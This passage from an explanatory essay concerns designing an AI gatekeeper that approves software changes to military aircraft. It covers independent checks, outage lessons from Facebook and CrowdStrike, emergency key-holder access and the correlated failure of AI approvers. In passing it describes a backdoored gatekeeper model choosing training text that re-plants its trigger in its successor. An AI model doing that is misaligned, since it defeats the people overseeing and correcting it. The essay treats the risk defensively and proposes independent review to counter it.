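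A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so people still have to read that source for anything harmful. Engineers can first rebuild compiler A with itself and compare the results to check that they have the right tools and settings, but a corrupted compiler can pass this test.

The force could use Wheeler's method to check the compiler that builds the enforcement point. The method will not work on the gatekeeper's weights, because the force can seldom rebuild them exactly. If an enemy has planted a trigger in the current gatekeeper model, and the force lets that model choose the training text for its successor and approve the result, it could admit documents that plant the trigger again. A separate group, using a model from another supplier, should therefore choose the text and test the successor. This adds an independent check, though a weaker one than Wheeler's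 proof.

### When the gatekeeper must approve its own repair

Suppose a faulty update makes the gatekeeper crash whenever it starts. The fix is also a change, so it needs the gatekeeper's approval, but the gatekeeper is not running.

Facebook had a similar problem on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity disconnected the network between all its data centres. Facebook (2021) explains that an audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the tool, the company declined to add to its published account.

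The lost connection also disabled the means of repairing it. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew their own addresses from the internet, as designed. This broke many of the engineers' diagnostic tools, which depended on those servers. The company's separate emergency network for reaching its equipment also failed.

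DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that Facebook's outage lasted seven hours and that employees were locked out of their offices. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict building security and tamper-resistant equipment slowed them down. They could still repair the network because, once inside, they could work on the machines directly.

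Some simple arithmetic shows how much an outside repair is worth. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real gatekeeper. Suppose it fails on average once every 1,000 hours of operation, and people outside the system take four hours to repair it:

```
availability = 1000 / (1000 + 4) = 99.6%
```

Over a year, the force would have about nine failures and would be unable to make changes for about 35 hours in total.

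Now suppose that every repair needs the gatekeeper's approval. The first failure is then permanent. If failures occur at random at a constant average rate, the force can still make changes after a year only if the gatekeeper has never failed in 8,760 hours:

```
chance of no failure = e^(-8760/1000) = e^(-8.76) = about 0.02%
```

The force would have an even chance of losing the ability to make changes within the first 29 days.

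Better equipment would help less than an outside repair. A gatekeeper that failed on average once every 10,000 hours would still have only a 42% chance of lasting the year. Many real failures need only a restart, which does not involve a change. If restarting fixed 19 out of 20 failures of the original gatekeeper, the force would still have about a 35% chance of locking itself out of making changes within a year.

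### Approvers that fail together

The force could replace the single gatekeeper with three AI approvers and require any two to agree. If each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.03%, as with human key-holders.

AI approvers may not be independent, however. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance of one event that compromises all three, such as a poisoned document in text they all trained on. The calculation becomes:

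```
0.5% + (99.5% x 0.03%) = about 0.53%
```

The risk is now about 18 times as high, and adding more approvers hardly reduces it:

| Rule | Independent faults only | With a 0.5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | about 0.03% | about 0.53% |
| Three of five | about 0.001% | about 0.50% |

Halving the chance of a shared cause to 0.25% would lower the two-of-three figure to about 0.28%, so the force gains more by making its approvers different from each other than by adding more of them. These percentages are also illustrative. To measure shared mistakes, the force could give all its approvers the same sabotaged changes and count how often two or more approve the same one, though this test could miss a secret trigger.

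Three copies of one model would share any trigger in its weights. Models from different suppliers would make better approvers, but they may still run on the same cloud or read the same misleading fault log. Wheeler's methods for making a second compiler more independent include choosing a different implementation, time and environment. For AI approvers, that could mean running each supplier's model on separate computers and keeping an older model offline. One of the approvers could also be an engineer.

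### Emergency access

Emergency access is a separate, guarded way to make a change when the normal route has failed. It can use the same enforcement point, so that the aircraft still checks every installation:

```
install the file if

     the gatekeeper has signed it

or   any two of three emergency key-holders have signed it,
     and it is on the list of known-good versions
```

The three key-holders keep their keys offline, in different places, on devices that work without the gatekeeper or its network. Many organisations learned why this matters during the CrowdStrike outage. To repair a computer, staff had to restart it in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If BitLocker had encrypted the disk, they also needed a recovery key. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that some organisations could not readily get their keys because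 of the outage. The CyberWire's *Understanding the CrowdStrike-induced Microsoft outage* warns that keys may have been stored on the affected systems.

The same mistake is possible with military emergency accounts. The DoD list of zero-trust activities calls for controlling emergency accounts through a privileged access management tool, where applications support it. Such a tool controls the use of powerful accounts and shows who used them, which is sensible in normal conditions. But if the tool runs on the same servers as the gatekeeper, both could fail together, so the force needs an offline way to use at least one emergency account.

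A known-good image is a complete copy of software that people have already tested and signed. For the gatekeeper, it would include everything needed to run the model, not just the weights. The force could keep it on write-once discs beside a spare computer. Restoring a tested copy is much safer than writing new code in a crisis. If the emergency keys only allow such restores, a thief who stole them could reinstall an old version but could not add a new program. The force should remove a version with a known flaw from the list of approved copies once it has tested a replacement.

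Sometimes no known-good version will solve the problem, for example if all of them contain the same dangerous fault. The force then needs a slower procedure for new code, with independent review, signatures from all three key-holders and a first installation on a grounded aircraft.

Every use of emergency access should set off an alarm at another site and create a record that neither the gatekeeper nor the key-holders can erase. A legitimate user will already have told the security staff to expect the alarm. If the alarm depends on the network that has failed, the key-holders can report by radio or telephone, and the aircraft can keep its own record until the connection returns.

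The permission should also expire. It might cover one file on one aircraft for four hours. If the aircraft has no reliable clock, the permission can work only once, with a monotonic counter to prevent reuse. Without a limit, staff could use an emergency permission to avoid the gatekeeper whenever it was slow.

Finally, people have to rehearse using their backup access. Whenever Childs took a long absence from his job in San Francisco, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the network passwords. Tong returned it unopened each time to show that he had not used them, so the city never found out whether they worked.

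Facebook regularly runs exercises called "storms", in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. After the 2021 outage, its engineers used that experience to bring services back gradually and avoid a surge in electricity use. But they had never rehearsed losing the whole network between data centres, which is what happened in 2021.

The force could rehearse by disconnecting the gatekeeper without warning the technicians, who would then have to find the key-holders, restore the known-good image on a spare computer and install a harmless change on a grounded aircraft. It should time the whole exercise, because a four-hour repair may take two days if one key-holder is on leave and another has forgotten a PIN. It should also rehearse replacing the enforcement point, since emergency signatures are useless if the program that checks them has failed.

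An uncrewed aircraft out of radio contact cannot wait for key-holders. A simple hardware timer could restart its computer from the known-good image if the gatekeeper stopped responding for several minutes. An enemy might trigger the timer, so the restored version would have to be safe to fly with.

### The risks of a second route

One objection to emergency access is that it gives an enemy a second target. For example, after a fire cut power to two sites on San Francisco's network in March 2008, Childs connected modems and other equipment there so that he could restore settings remotely. He had a legitimate reason, but the city had already rejected some of this equipment as unnecessary and insecure. The modems left no record of his access, and only he knew the passwords for the equipment.

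During the lockout, staff found two locked filing cabinets in Childs's laboratory with cables running into them. The devices inside could have let someone enter the network from outside. The city then had to look for intruders as well as recover its passwords, which made the response more expensive.

How much risk a second route adds depends on its design. Suppose the gatekeeper has a 1% chance of being compromised, and an emergency route would be compromised independently of it:

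| Emergency route | Chance that at least one route is compromised |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One person's password | 1.99% |
| Two of three key-holders | about 1.03% |
| Two of three, with a 0.5% shared cause | about 1.5% |

The objection is right about a single password, which nearly doubles the risk. Requiring two of three independent key-holders to agree adds very little risk, though a fault they shared would make this protection considerably weaker. Every compromise also counts as equally harmful in the table. If the emergency keys worked only for known-good versions, an enemy who stole two of them could do less damage.

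Without a second route, the force could lose all ability to make changes, as the repair arithmetic shows. It could reasonably accept that risk for a cheap drone that it can scrap and replace, but it should not do so for a fleet of crewed aircraft or for the gatekeeper itself.

The force also has to decide how hard the emergency route should be to use. In its account, Facebook concludes that better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. An air force at war might choose differently, since an enemy could cause the failure just before an attack. The air force could keep the emergency keys closer to the aircraft during a conflict and still require two people to use them.

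Even a well-designed backup route is useless if nobody knows how to operate it. If an AI gatekeeper handles every change for five years, technicians who joined during that time may never have installed software without it, and reviewers may have grown used to reading its conclusions before the code. Annual rehearsals will help staff remember the steps but give them little practice in judging whether a correction is safe.

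The force could maintain that skill by giving people some of the routine work. If a base makes 200 changes a year, its five reviewers might assess 20 of them, four each, without seeing the gatekeeper's assessment. They would work more slowly than the AI and sometimes make mistakes, so the force should choose changes that are not urgent and test them on a grounded aircraft. The gatekeeper could assess the same changes separately, and engineers could then investigate each disagreement. This would reveal some of the gatekeeper's wrong approvals and refusals while people could still recognise them.
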